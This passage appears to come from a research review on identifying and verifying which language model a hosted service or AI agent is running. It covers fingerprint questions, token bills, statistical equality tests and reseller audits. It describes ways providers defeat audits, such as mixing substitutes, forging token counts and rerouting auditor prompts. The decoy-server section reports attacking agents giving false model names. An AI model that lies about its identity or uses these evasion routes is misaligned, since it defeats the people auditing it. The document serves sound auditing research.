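Suppose the question is "Name a smell" and the service answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Model A gave that answer in 6 of 8 samples, model B never did, and V is 10. The rule estimates the probability of "petrichor" as (6 + 0.1) / (8 + 1) ≈ 0.68 for A and 0.1 / 9 ≈ 0.011 for B, so the answer favours A by 61 to 1. Suppose the service then names Rumi as a poet, an answer that A gave in 2 of 8 samples and B in 5. The ratio for this answer is 2.1 / 5.1 ≈ 0.41, which favours B. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 25 to 1 in favour of A.

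Adding 0.1 to each count prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a model, which would be rash after only eight samples. But the ratio depends heavily on the amount added. "Petrichor" favours A by 61 to 1 with 0.1, but would favour it by 601 to 1 with 0.01 and by only 7 to 1 with 1. Parikh found that 0.01 and 0.1 identified models equally accurately, and that using 1 lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Accuracy therefore can't show whether 61 or 601 better measures the strength of the evidence. An expert would have to calibrate either number on models whose identity was known before giving it to a court.

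To measure accuracy, Parikh repeatedly held back two of each model's eight answers to each question and built the profile from the other six. The table shows how often the method named the exact model. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

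With 96 questions, the only remaining errors were mix-ups between models in the same family. On the 66 questions that every model answered eight times, the scoring rule was right 92% of the time from 40 answers, compared with 65% for choosing the model at the smallest Jensen–Shannon distance. One or two answers per question are too few to estimate a distribution, but even one rare answer can be strong evidence for a particular model.

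Small changes to a question can make it much better at telling models apart. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked four models which animal on a list was the most iconic symbol of Africa, and all four chose the lion every time. When asked simply to choose one African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose the elephant and Gemini 3.7 Flash usually chose the zebra. Ten multiple-choice questions refined in this way identified 25 models with 99.0% accuracy.

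### When the ratios can be multiplied

Two answers of "petrichor" would favour A by 61 × 61, or 3,721 to 1, but only if the answers are independent once the model and its configuration are fixed. Each question needs a separate request, because a model that can see its first answer in the same conversation may repeat or avoid it. A service might also store its first answer and send it again, in which case a hundred identical replies would give no more evidence than one. Bruckner looked for this by checking whether repeated answers came back unusually fast and found no sign of it. About 13% of the requests used a cache, but it stored only the processing of the question, so the model still generated a new answer each time.

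Sending each question in a separate request doesn't make the answers independent if a hidden system prompt shifts many of them at once. Forty answers might then all favour the wrong model because of that prompt, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would wrongly treat them as forty independent pieces of evidence.

Errors in the profile also multiply across answers. If B really says "petrichor" 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that the word won't appear in any of eight samples. The ratio would then be 61 to 1 when it should be about 7 to 1, and two such answers would count for 3,721 to 1 when they should count for about 50 to 1. Collecting more samples from the candidates reduces this error, but repeating a question to the suspect service makes it worse.

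The method in *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need to assume that the observations are independent. It asks a model for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in a single reply, so each number can depend on those before it. A classifier then combines statistics about the sequence, such as how often each number and final digit appears, with a small neural network that reads the numbers in order. It identified which of 51 models had produced a reply with 92.72% accuracy, or about 50% when given only the first 32 integers. Leaving out the neural network lowered accuracy by only 1.45 percentage points, so most of the accuracy comes from the statistics.

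Accuracy rose to 97.12% with four replies from the same model, and all remaining errors were confusions between models from the same developer. But Meng and colleagues built 5,867 groups of four from only 756 replies, so many groups overlap and the effective sample is smaller than 5,867. They also collected replies through several interfaces without controlling the system prompts or reasoning settings, so some of the accuracy could come from differences in how they accessed each model.

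### Other hosts and hidden instructions

Parikh tested the one-word method on a second host, DeepInfra, which served ten of the 94 models under random code names. Parikh's program recorded its guesses before reading the key, and all ten were right. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 69% to 100%. The program got eight right using only the 20 best questions. DeepInfra is also one of OpenRouter's providers, so some of the reference answers may have come from it, which would make the test easier than one on a separate host.

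System prompts lower accuracy more. Parikh gave 14 models either the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." or one that introduced the model as Ava, a friendly assistant, and compared their answers with profiles collected without a system prompt. The first prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points and the second by 9 to 16, depending on the number of questions. Asking 31 questions four times each brought accuracy back up to 94% with the first prompt and 91% with the second. Both prompts are a single short sentence, and Parikh didn't test detailed instructions like those a talking toy might use.

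### An audit of 96 endpoints

In October 2026 Parikh applied the method to 96 OpenRouter endpoints advertised as serving 13 open-weight models. Each endpoint answered the 96 questions four times, and the audit cost $7.20. Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model.

One of the four exceptions was an endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Of the 94 candidates, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched its answers best, and Maverick ranked 91st. When asked for its name and maker, the endpoint returned Gemma 4 in two of three replies, while Maverick endpoints from two other providers always returned Llama and Meta. The billed token counts also matched Gemma 4. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same message can produce a different number of tokens on different models. The suspect endpoint billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens,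 the same as Gemma 4 elsewhere, while the other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21.

This is strong evidence of substitution, because all three kinds of evidence would have to err in the same direction for the conclusion to be wrong. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but it did not address the token counts, which OpenRouter reproduced in its own tests. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. Before that, users could reach it without choosing it. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a provider, and four came back with Gemma's token counts.

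The other three exceptions show why a mismatch needs investigation. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers' K2.5 endpoints when Parikh turned their reasoning off. The most likely explanation is that the first endpoint also had reasoning off, although its answers can't rule out the older model. Parikh could not resolve the mismatches for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral ran the Mistral Small endpoint itself and might have been serving a newer release under the old name or adding hidden text.

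If all three of these endpoints were running the weights they claimed, the method wrongly flagged three of 95 honest endpoints, or about 3%. Even with this low false-positive rate, only one in four flags would have been correct.

### What token bills reveal

Bills can also reveal that a provider adds text before the customer's message. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Differences between tokenizers can't explain a gap that large, and the gap was 1,235 tokens for every message Parikh sent, which suggests a fixed block of hidden text. Parikh couldn't see the text or tell whether OpenRouter or Grok's developer had added it. The same question was billed as 243 tokens on Writer's Palmyra X5, whose answers closely resemble those of a Qwen model.

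Extra tokens on a bill don't by themselves show that a model was substituted. Parikh could compare 95 endpoints with others serving the same model. Nineteen of them charged for extra tokens, and 15 of those 19 still matched their claimed model. A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text either. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date although the question was billed as only 11 tokens, the same number as on GPT-6 models that didn't give it, so the date must have reached GPT-5.5 without being billed.

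Xi uses token counts to identify models that make no claim about who they are. If a service adds hidden text s to every message u, and its tokenizer splits a text into T tokens, the bill is

T(s) + T(u).

When two services share a tokenizer, a message adds the same number of tokens to each service's bill, so the difference between their billed token counts is the same for every message. For example, if one adds 80 hidden tokens and the other adds 5, the difference is always 75. If the difference changes with the message, the services probably use different tokenizers, unless one of them varies its hidden text or misreports its counts.

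The token-count test is the third of four stages in Xi's protocol. An auditor first looks in web archives for the specifications that the anonymous model had at launch, since providers sometimes change them later. The auditor then searches the marketplace's catalogue for models with matching specifications. For the anonymous Ox Alpha, matching the maximum input and output lengths narrowed 422 models to six. After the token-count test, the auditor tests the model's behaviour, such as which recent events it knows about.

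Ox Alpha's billed token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on short questions and on long texts in Chinese and English. The long texts were essential because three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short questions. For one of them, the difference ranged from 69 to 77 tokens over the full set of messages. The older GLM-5.2 also passed the test because it shares GLM-5.3's tokenizer, so the evidence for version 5.3 came from the specifications. The model's knowledge of recent events had suggested an earlier version, but proved less reliable.

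A dishonest intermediary can falsify token counts. In a controlled experiment, Xi served a Kimi model with token counts forged to match GLM, and the model passed the token test as GLM. But when Xi asked for the model's name, the reply was "Kimi". A stated name is weak evidence of a model's identity, but here it contradicted the token test, which was enough to show that something was wrong.

### Unknown models and past outputs

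Set questions can't identify a model that nobody has profiled. Parikh's method always chooses one of its 94 candidates, so a company's private fine-tune of Llama 3.3 would probably be identified as Llama 3.3. Parikh hasn't tested a way to reject unknown models, and Meng and colleagues tested only models their classifier already covered. Xi's token test can still suggest a family when the exact model is missing from the catalogue.

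Set questions also cannot show which model wrote an earlier text. Someone who had received harmful advice from the false Maverick endpoint in September could not rely on Parikh's October answers alone, and the endpoint could no longer be questioned after 20 October. Saved bills might help more, because the tokenizers for Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick are public. A customer who had kept each prompt and its billed token count could check which tokenizer gives the same count. That could expose the swap even after the endpoint closed, but it would identify only the tokenizer, which several checkpoints may share.

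## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Verification compares a service's answers with a reference sample, so it can expose a substitute that nobody has profiled. For an open-weight model, the auditor can collect the sample from a local copy. For a closed model, the sample has to come from the developer's own service, so the auditor must trust the developer's claim about which model that service runs.

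### Comparing two sets of answers

In Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing (MET), the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference copy, with the same temperature and length limit. Their main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts. The service and the reference copy each generated about ten continuations per prompt, of up to 50 tokens each.

The auditor then measures how alike the continuations are. The similarity k of two continuations of the same prompt is the share of positions at which they have the same token. If y and y′ are independent continuations from the reference P, and z and z′ are independent continuations from the service Q, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

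MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over prompts and continuations. Suppose two reference continuations match at 24% of positions on average, two from the service match at 28%, and one of each matches at 25%. The MMD is then 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.50 = 0.02. If both sources had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be 0.

An MMD estimate from a few hundred texts will rarely be exactly 0, even for an honest service. A permutation test shows whether it is larger than chance would produce. The auditor pools the service's texts with the reference texts, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The results show how large the MMD gets by chance. If the original MMD was 0.02 and 8 of the 1,000 shuffles reach that value, the p-value is 0.008, and an auditor who accepts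 a false-positive rate of 1% would flag the service.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With ten continuations per prompt, MET had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. Many services return only plain text, so auditors often have to compare characters instead of tokens. Power was lower when Gao and colleagues did this. The table gives the power of the character-based test at a false-positive rate of 5%.

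| What the service ran instead of Llama 3.1 8B | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| The same model at 4-bit precision | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 75% |
| The same model at 8-bit precision | 7% |

A power of 7% is barely above the false-positive rate, so this version of the test can hardly detect 8-bit quantization at all.

In their 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues passed an endpoint if its output matched that of Meta's published weights at either full or half precision. Of the 31 endpoints, 11 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. All twelve endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together.

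Perplexity may still have run the right models. Its answers seemed less varied than the reference answers, which a change in sampling settings could cause. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but a badly configured copy of the right model can differ that much too.

### The case against testing outputs

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that text alone isn't enough to reliably audit a provider determined to cheat. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Benchmark scores were little better for telling the versions apart. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

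Exact matching, by contrast, produces false accusations. Cai and colleagues compared several services' greedy-decoded answers to 100 prompts with those from their own copies of the models, and the outputs never matched exactly. An auditor who relied on this check would have accused every service in the study of running a different model from the one it named.

The classifiers judged one text at a time, so their failure doesn't rule out tests that pool hundreds of texts. But Cai and colleagues also found that a provider can defeat MET by mixing. When one answer in five came from an 8-bit copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. The formula explains much of this. If a share ε of the answers comes from a substitute R, then

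MMD(P, mixture) = ε² × MMD(P, R).

A service that swaps 20% of its requests is therefore only 4% as far from the reference as one that swaps them all.

A provider could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but a provider can stop reporting them. They prefer trusted hardware that attests to the weights it is running, but this requires the provider's cooperation.

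### Looking for individual odd answers

Later methods are meant to make it harder for a service to recognise an audit or hide that it mixes in another model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) send each prompt to the service only once, and the prompts can look like ordinary traffic. The auditor also runs the same prompt many times, say 100, on a local copy of the claimed model. The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how highly the claimed model ranks their tokens, and records the position of the service's answer in that order. If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any position, so over many prompts the positions should spread evenly. If it runs a substitute, they will tend to cluster.

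Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test detected quantized copies, harmful fine-tunes and substituted models better than earlier methods when the number of queries was small. It needs a local copy of the named model, so it works only for open-weight models. They had not tested it against a provider who knows the method and might reroute the prompts most likely to give unusual ranks.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a test for services that send only some requests to a substitute model. The auditor repeatedly asks the service for something random, such as a string of digits. A classifier trained on answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes then scores each answer by how much it differs from the claimed model's answers. The auditor counts answers that score above a threshold as atypical.

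Let a be the share of atypical answers expected from the honest model, q the share expected from the substitute, and f the share observed. If the service swaps a fraction ε of requests, then f = (1 − ε)a + εq, which gives

ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

Suppose 20% of the answers are atypical, and the named model gives atypical answers 5% of the time and the substitute 55%. The estimated share of answers from the substitute is then (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.30, or 30%. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, its rate of atypical answers could be as high as 100%, which gives a lower bound of 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. The estimate is also rough for small samples. With 80 answers, chance variation in the number of atypical answers alone gives a 95% interval from about 12% to 48%.

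Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS by mixing real answers from pairs of models, drawn from 17 commercial and open models. When 30% of the answers came from the substitute model, IRIS detected the mixing 85% of the time on average using 80 queries, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that IRIS could already separate well. The other 54 were mostly closely related models or models whose answers were not distinctive. Even if IRIS detected no mixing in those 54 pairs, its average detection rate across all pairs would be about 68%.

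For a typical pair of models, the test needed 8 queries when 40% of answers came from the substitute model, 16 when 20% did, and 32 when 10% did. This doubling depends on the named model almost never giving atypical answers. Otherwise, halving the substitute's share can quadruple the number of queries needed.

A test for partial swaps also has to tolerate honest differences in how providers run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for doing this with open-weight models. A local copy of the claimed model calculates how surprising each token of an answer is:

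z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²).

Here s_t is minus the log probability of the actual token, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of that quantity for a token sampled from the model. An answer whose s_t values sum to 45, when the expected sum is 30 with a variance of 16, has z = 15 / 4 = 3.75. The auditor first adjusts for the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical, because legitimate changes of settings tend to shift all the answers together. Answers that still score above 3 count as outliers, and the auditor flags the service if it has more outliers than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 approved configurations.

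On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When about 20 of 200 requests went to the substitute, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, MET and the rank-based test had no power against the main substitutes, although both were adapted versions run by a competing method's developers.

*API-TAIL* also reports that its method can fail under ordinary user settings. It caught a 10% swap of Qwen3.8-27B for the older Qwen3.6-27B 69% of the time when the older model came from one provider, but never when it came from the developer's own platform. The method also counts services with 8-bit weights as honest, so it does not address Cai and colleagues' objection about quantization.

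*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests closed models with questions about facts at the limit of the model's recall. The auditor uses the claimed model to generate questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, then keeps those that the model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Other models are less likely to repeat the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 224 such questions and changed 1.3% of its answers when asked again. Because that measured rate could be low by chance, the test allows for a true rate of up to about 4.4% and flags a service only if its answers disagree more often than that rate could plausibly explain. At one reseller, 43.8% of answers disagreed.

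KBF caught all 155 swaps for a cheaper or similarly priced model. It raised no false alarms on 16 endpoints that ran the model they named, or on 28 more in a later round. If those trials were independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. KBF is less sensitive when a service sends only some requests to another model. Two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of detecting this only once the share sent reached 15% to 34% for a budget model, or 22% to 55% for a model of the same class.

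In the same tests, IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints, or 25%, compared with the 1.7% its developers reported. MET wrongly flagged only one, but it performed much worse when services added system prompts. Each method looks best in its own developers' experiments, so an auditor would need to measure the false-positive rate again on the services being tested.

These results don't show what happens when a provider prepares for the audit. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite evidence that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits. The auditor's job is easier if the provider cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor prepares a secret signal for each model, and the provider adds that signal to the summaries of reasoning that some services display. The signal can be evidence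 of which model wrote the summary, but the provider could still have used another model for the answer.

### Version changes and serving noise

To detect a change in a service, an auditor needs to know how much its outputs vary when it hasn't changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the service hasn't changed, partly because services process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation.

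The test therefore compares averages over several requests. If token i has an average log probability of a_i in the earlier sample and b_i in the later one, the distance over n tokens is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|.

Suppose the averages for two tokens move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.53 and −1.10. S, the mean absolute change, is then (0.03 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.065. A permutation test shows whether this change is larger than ordinary fluctuation.

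Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on small models that they had altered slightly, and found that the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across all the alterations, it ranked a changed model as more different than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for MET. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for MET.

Researchers used a test based on log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found signs of about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The test can't distinguish new weights from new software or different chips, so some of these changes may not be model swaps. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter supplied the log probabilities the test requires.

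Without log probabilities, it is easy to mistake noise for a change of model. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a language model to rank ten candidate answers. One of the criteria they set in advance was that at least 99 of 100 identical requests should produce the same ranking the next day. Only 78 did, although the model name and all the other recorded details were unchanged.

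Further tests suggested that the cause was noise rather than an overnight update. Agreement was 0.805 between repeats on the same day and 0.800 between repeats on different days. Four providers had median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88, and none of the information they returned with the answers predicted which would be more stable. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model themselves with software designed to prevent batch effects. The software helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose 8.4-fold under heavy load.

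A full ranking is unusually fragile because two near-equal candidates trading places counts as a disagreement. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, so the 0.78 agreement rate isn't a general measure of how consistently models answer. But it shows why an auditor should first repeat requests to the reference service on the same day. Without that step, an auditor might have reported the 22% disagreement as a new version.

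### Resellers of closed models

Some people can't buy access to closed models from the developers, because it isn't sold where they live or they can't afford it. Resellers offer them models under the same names without documenting where the access comes from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. The researchers found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. If a reseller substituted another model, the papers that used its service may report findings about a model they weren't meant to study.

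Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, the set of crafted questions, with a database that included newer models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers best matched a different model. Three more matched the named model unusually poorly.

Lower accuracy, odd response times or a failed MET comparison show only that a service behaves differently from the official one, not that it runs a different model. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then, they treat the match only as support for that conclusion and infer nothing about the reseller's intent.

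A service can pass a fingerprint test and still give much less accurate answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint was correct at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 83.8% on Google's own service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited.

At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on a mathematics competition. A model that small is very unlikely to have scored that well. The resellers may have used a stronger model that was missing from the fingerprint database, or sent the hard questions to another model, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. The tests are better evidence that the resellers' service differed from the official one than that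 it ran GLM-4-9B.

Four of the eleven failing endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one they advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap, so these mismatches may be LLMmap's errors in distinguishing closely related models.

Most of the eleven failures are probably real mismatches, though the likely number of false alarms depends on which estimate of LLMmap's false-positive rate is right. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 3% on six endpoints they set up themselves, three of them honest. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm. Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, a rate that would produce seven or eight. However, Zhang and colleagues' version correctly identified all eight official services, which would happen only about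 5% of the time if its error rate were that high.

### Why audits report such different rates

| Audit | What it tested | Method | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies | MET | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three shadow resellers | LLMmap | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms | KBF | 7 (25%) |
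| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model | IRIS | 14 (93%) |

The audits covered different markets, from large cloud companies to resellers whose owners are mostly anonymous, and used different tests, so their percentages don't estimate a single rate of cheating. Parikh's audit passed 92 of 96 endpoints. An endpoint passed if its closest match among 94 models was the advertised one, so a heavily quantized copy could pass. The IRIS comparison tested whether two providers' answers differed at all. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the 14 differences to quantization and to variations in the software that runs the model, so a provider in one of those pairs may have been serving exactly the model it named.

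Whether an endpoint passes can depend on the prompts. One reseller's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed MET on mathematics problems but failed it on science questions. The threshold also matters, because two of the seven endpoints that Fang and colleagues flagged were close to the cut-off.

The result of an audit can depend on which price tier is tested. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, Fang and colleagues flagged five of the cheaper endpoints and one of the more expensive ones. Testing only the cheaper tier would have given a failure rate of 71%, compared with 14% for the more expensive tier.

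## Attributing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent combines a language model with tools that let it act, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model chooses each action, and a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The same model can run in many harnesses, so an investigator may have to identify both the model and the harness.

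### What an agent leaves behind

A model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its settings. The operator, the person or firm running the agent, can save every call and its result, but everyone else sees only the effects. A website's owner sees requests, clicks and completed forms. The maintainers of a software project see commits (saved changes to the code) and their messages. The victim of a break-in may find commands in a server's logs and new files on its disk.

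Most of these traces contain little or no prose, so a classifier trained on essays has almost no text to analyze. A web request may consist of an address and a few search terms. Even a customer who queries a model directly may get no prose, because some services return only the tool call when a model uses a tool, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentProv*.

Investigators occasionally get hold of the operator's records by luck. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking campaign in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed.

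### Comparing choices of tools

AgentProv is a verification test that compares which tools a model picks and ignores wording. The auditor prepares 20 situations, each with a neutral request and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as email tools named after Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The auditor runs each situation 50 times on the suspect endpoint and 50 times on a trusted reference. The tool descriptions have matching lengths, and the order of the tools changes at random so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't skew the results. Calling no tool, or writing a malformed call, counts as an outcome of its own.

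This gives 1,000 choices from each source, and the fingerprint is the share that fell on each option. If r_i is the reference's share for option i and s_i is the suspect's, the test statistic is the squared distance

T = Σ_i (r_i − s_i)².

Suppose in one situation the reference picks Gmail 40 times and Outlook 10 times, while the suspect picks each 25 times. As shares of 1,000 choices, these are 0.040 and 0.010 for the reference, and 0.025 and 0.025 for the suspect. Both differences are 0.015, so this situation adds 2 × 0.015² = 0.00045 to T. A permutation test then checks whether T is larger than chance would produce.

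Wang and colleagues tested this on 36 open-weight checkpoints with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints and never flagged a checkpoint compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models, again with no false alarms. MET and the rank-based test also distinguished all 630 open-weight pairs, but AgentProv raised fewer false alarms than they did when the researchers added a system prompt without changing the weights.

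| System prompt added | MET | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 7% |

This is probably because developers train tool use into the weights, so a short added instruction changes a model's wording more than its choice of tool. However, the 7% rate comes from one false alarm in 15 trials on five small models. Even if the trials were independent, the true rate could be as high as 32%. Real system prompts are also often much longer than 50 tokens.

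AgentProv accepted seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints, while the rank-based test accepted two and MET accepted one. Five of the nine reported extra input tokens, which suggests a hidden prompt and might explain many of the text tests' rejections. But nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints were running, so AgentProv may also have missed real differences.

Cheating by imitation didn't work well. GPT-4o mini failed as a stand-in for GPT-4o even when its system prompt included examples of GPT-4o's choices. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on a larger one's tool calls passed on the situations it had trained on but failed on new ones. Mixing in genuine answers worked much better, as it does against MET. A service that claimed to run GPT-5.4 passed while sending 60% of its requests to GPT-5.4 mini.

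AgentProv tests a live endpoint and can't attribute a past action. A log of a real task usually records a single choice among the tools the agent had, and often only one of those tools could have done the task. An investigator can't go back and collect the other 49 samples the test needs.

### Browsing behaviour and code

Attributing a past action means working from the traces it left. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. F1 scores for identifying a model from these records ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The average over all models and tasks was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.72 after a hundred and 0.75 for complete visits.

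The timing of actions was the strongest clue. Random delays therefore lowered the classifier's performance, but retraining it on delayed traces restored most of it. Changing the harness had a larger effect. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another performed almost at chance, and it reached 0.74 to 0.81 only after training on both. The researchers didn't vary the chip type or server location, either of which could also change the timing.

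The classifier also had trouble recognising models that were not in its training data as unknown. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training. When the researchers left it out, the classifier was worse than chance at recognising it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks. A website that relied on this classifier would often have attributed Seed's visits to another model.

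Code contributions are easier to attribute, at least to a product. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier using 41 features of the messages, structure and code identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.972. According to *AgenTag* (2026), 97% of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit called "Initial plan", and Claude Code writes unusually long commit messages.

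A developer who wanted to hide an agent's involvement could rewrite those messages in a minute. Even a pull request that clearly came from Copilot may provide very little evidence of which checkpoint wrote the code, because tools such as Copilot and Cursor let users choose among models from several developers.

### Decoy servers

A defender can't question an attacking agent, but can control what it finds. Pasquini, who also led the work on LLMmap, and colleagues built decoy servers that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, in return for information. One decoy opens a session only after the visitor names its model. It then requires written records, such as a risk assessment, before releasing anything. This gives the defender prose to analyse, whereas an ordinary server would have recorded only commands.

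The researchers sent agents running on 15 models to attack three decoys, with tasks ranging from stealing credentials to leaving themselves a way back in. In 32% of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name. The most common false names belonged to retired models, and agents running on 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in 69 spellings, and gave the correct name only once.

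Pasquini and colleagues therefore discard names on a list of common false answers and accept the first plausible name that remains. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name. When no plausible name remains, a classifier compares the agent's written records with samples from known models.

| Evidence | First decoy | Second decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
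| Writing only | 45% | 54% |
| Name, or writing if no valid name | 91% | 92% |

The third decoy collected no prose and identified the model from its declared name 84% of the time. Accuracy from writing alone fell by at most four points when the classifier had never seen the agent's harness. Accuracy from browsing behaviour fell much more, which suggests that the harness affects a model's clicks and pauses more than its wording.

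An attacker can defeat the naming rule by telling the agent to give a believable false name. In a test with six models, this instruction made the declared names uninformative, though the agents' writing still contained useful evidence. The combined method would then often return the false name, because it uses the writing only when no valid name appears. A defender who suspected deception would have to rely on the writing alone, which identifies the right model only about half the time even without deception.

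An agent's behavior can also reveal which harness it runs in. One decoy exposes passwords and access tokens in a log. Hermes Agent shortens certain tokens before the model sees them, so an agent that later tries to log in with a shortened token has probably been running in Hermes. The same decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up, because each harness has its own time limit. Rules of this kind identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

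### Declared identity

Operators who want their AI agents to be recognized can have them identify themselves to websites. The simplest way is a line of text in each web request that names the software, but anyone can copy that line. A signed request is harder to fake. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the address and the time, and the website checks the signature with the published key.

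A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the request, but not which model chose the action. An operator could name the model in the signed text, which would make the statement difficult to disown later, but the operator could still name the wrong model. The main benefit of a signature is that the website's owner knows whom to ask.

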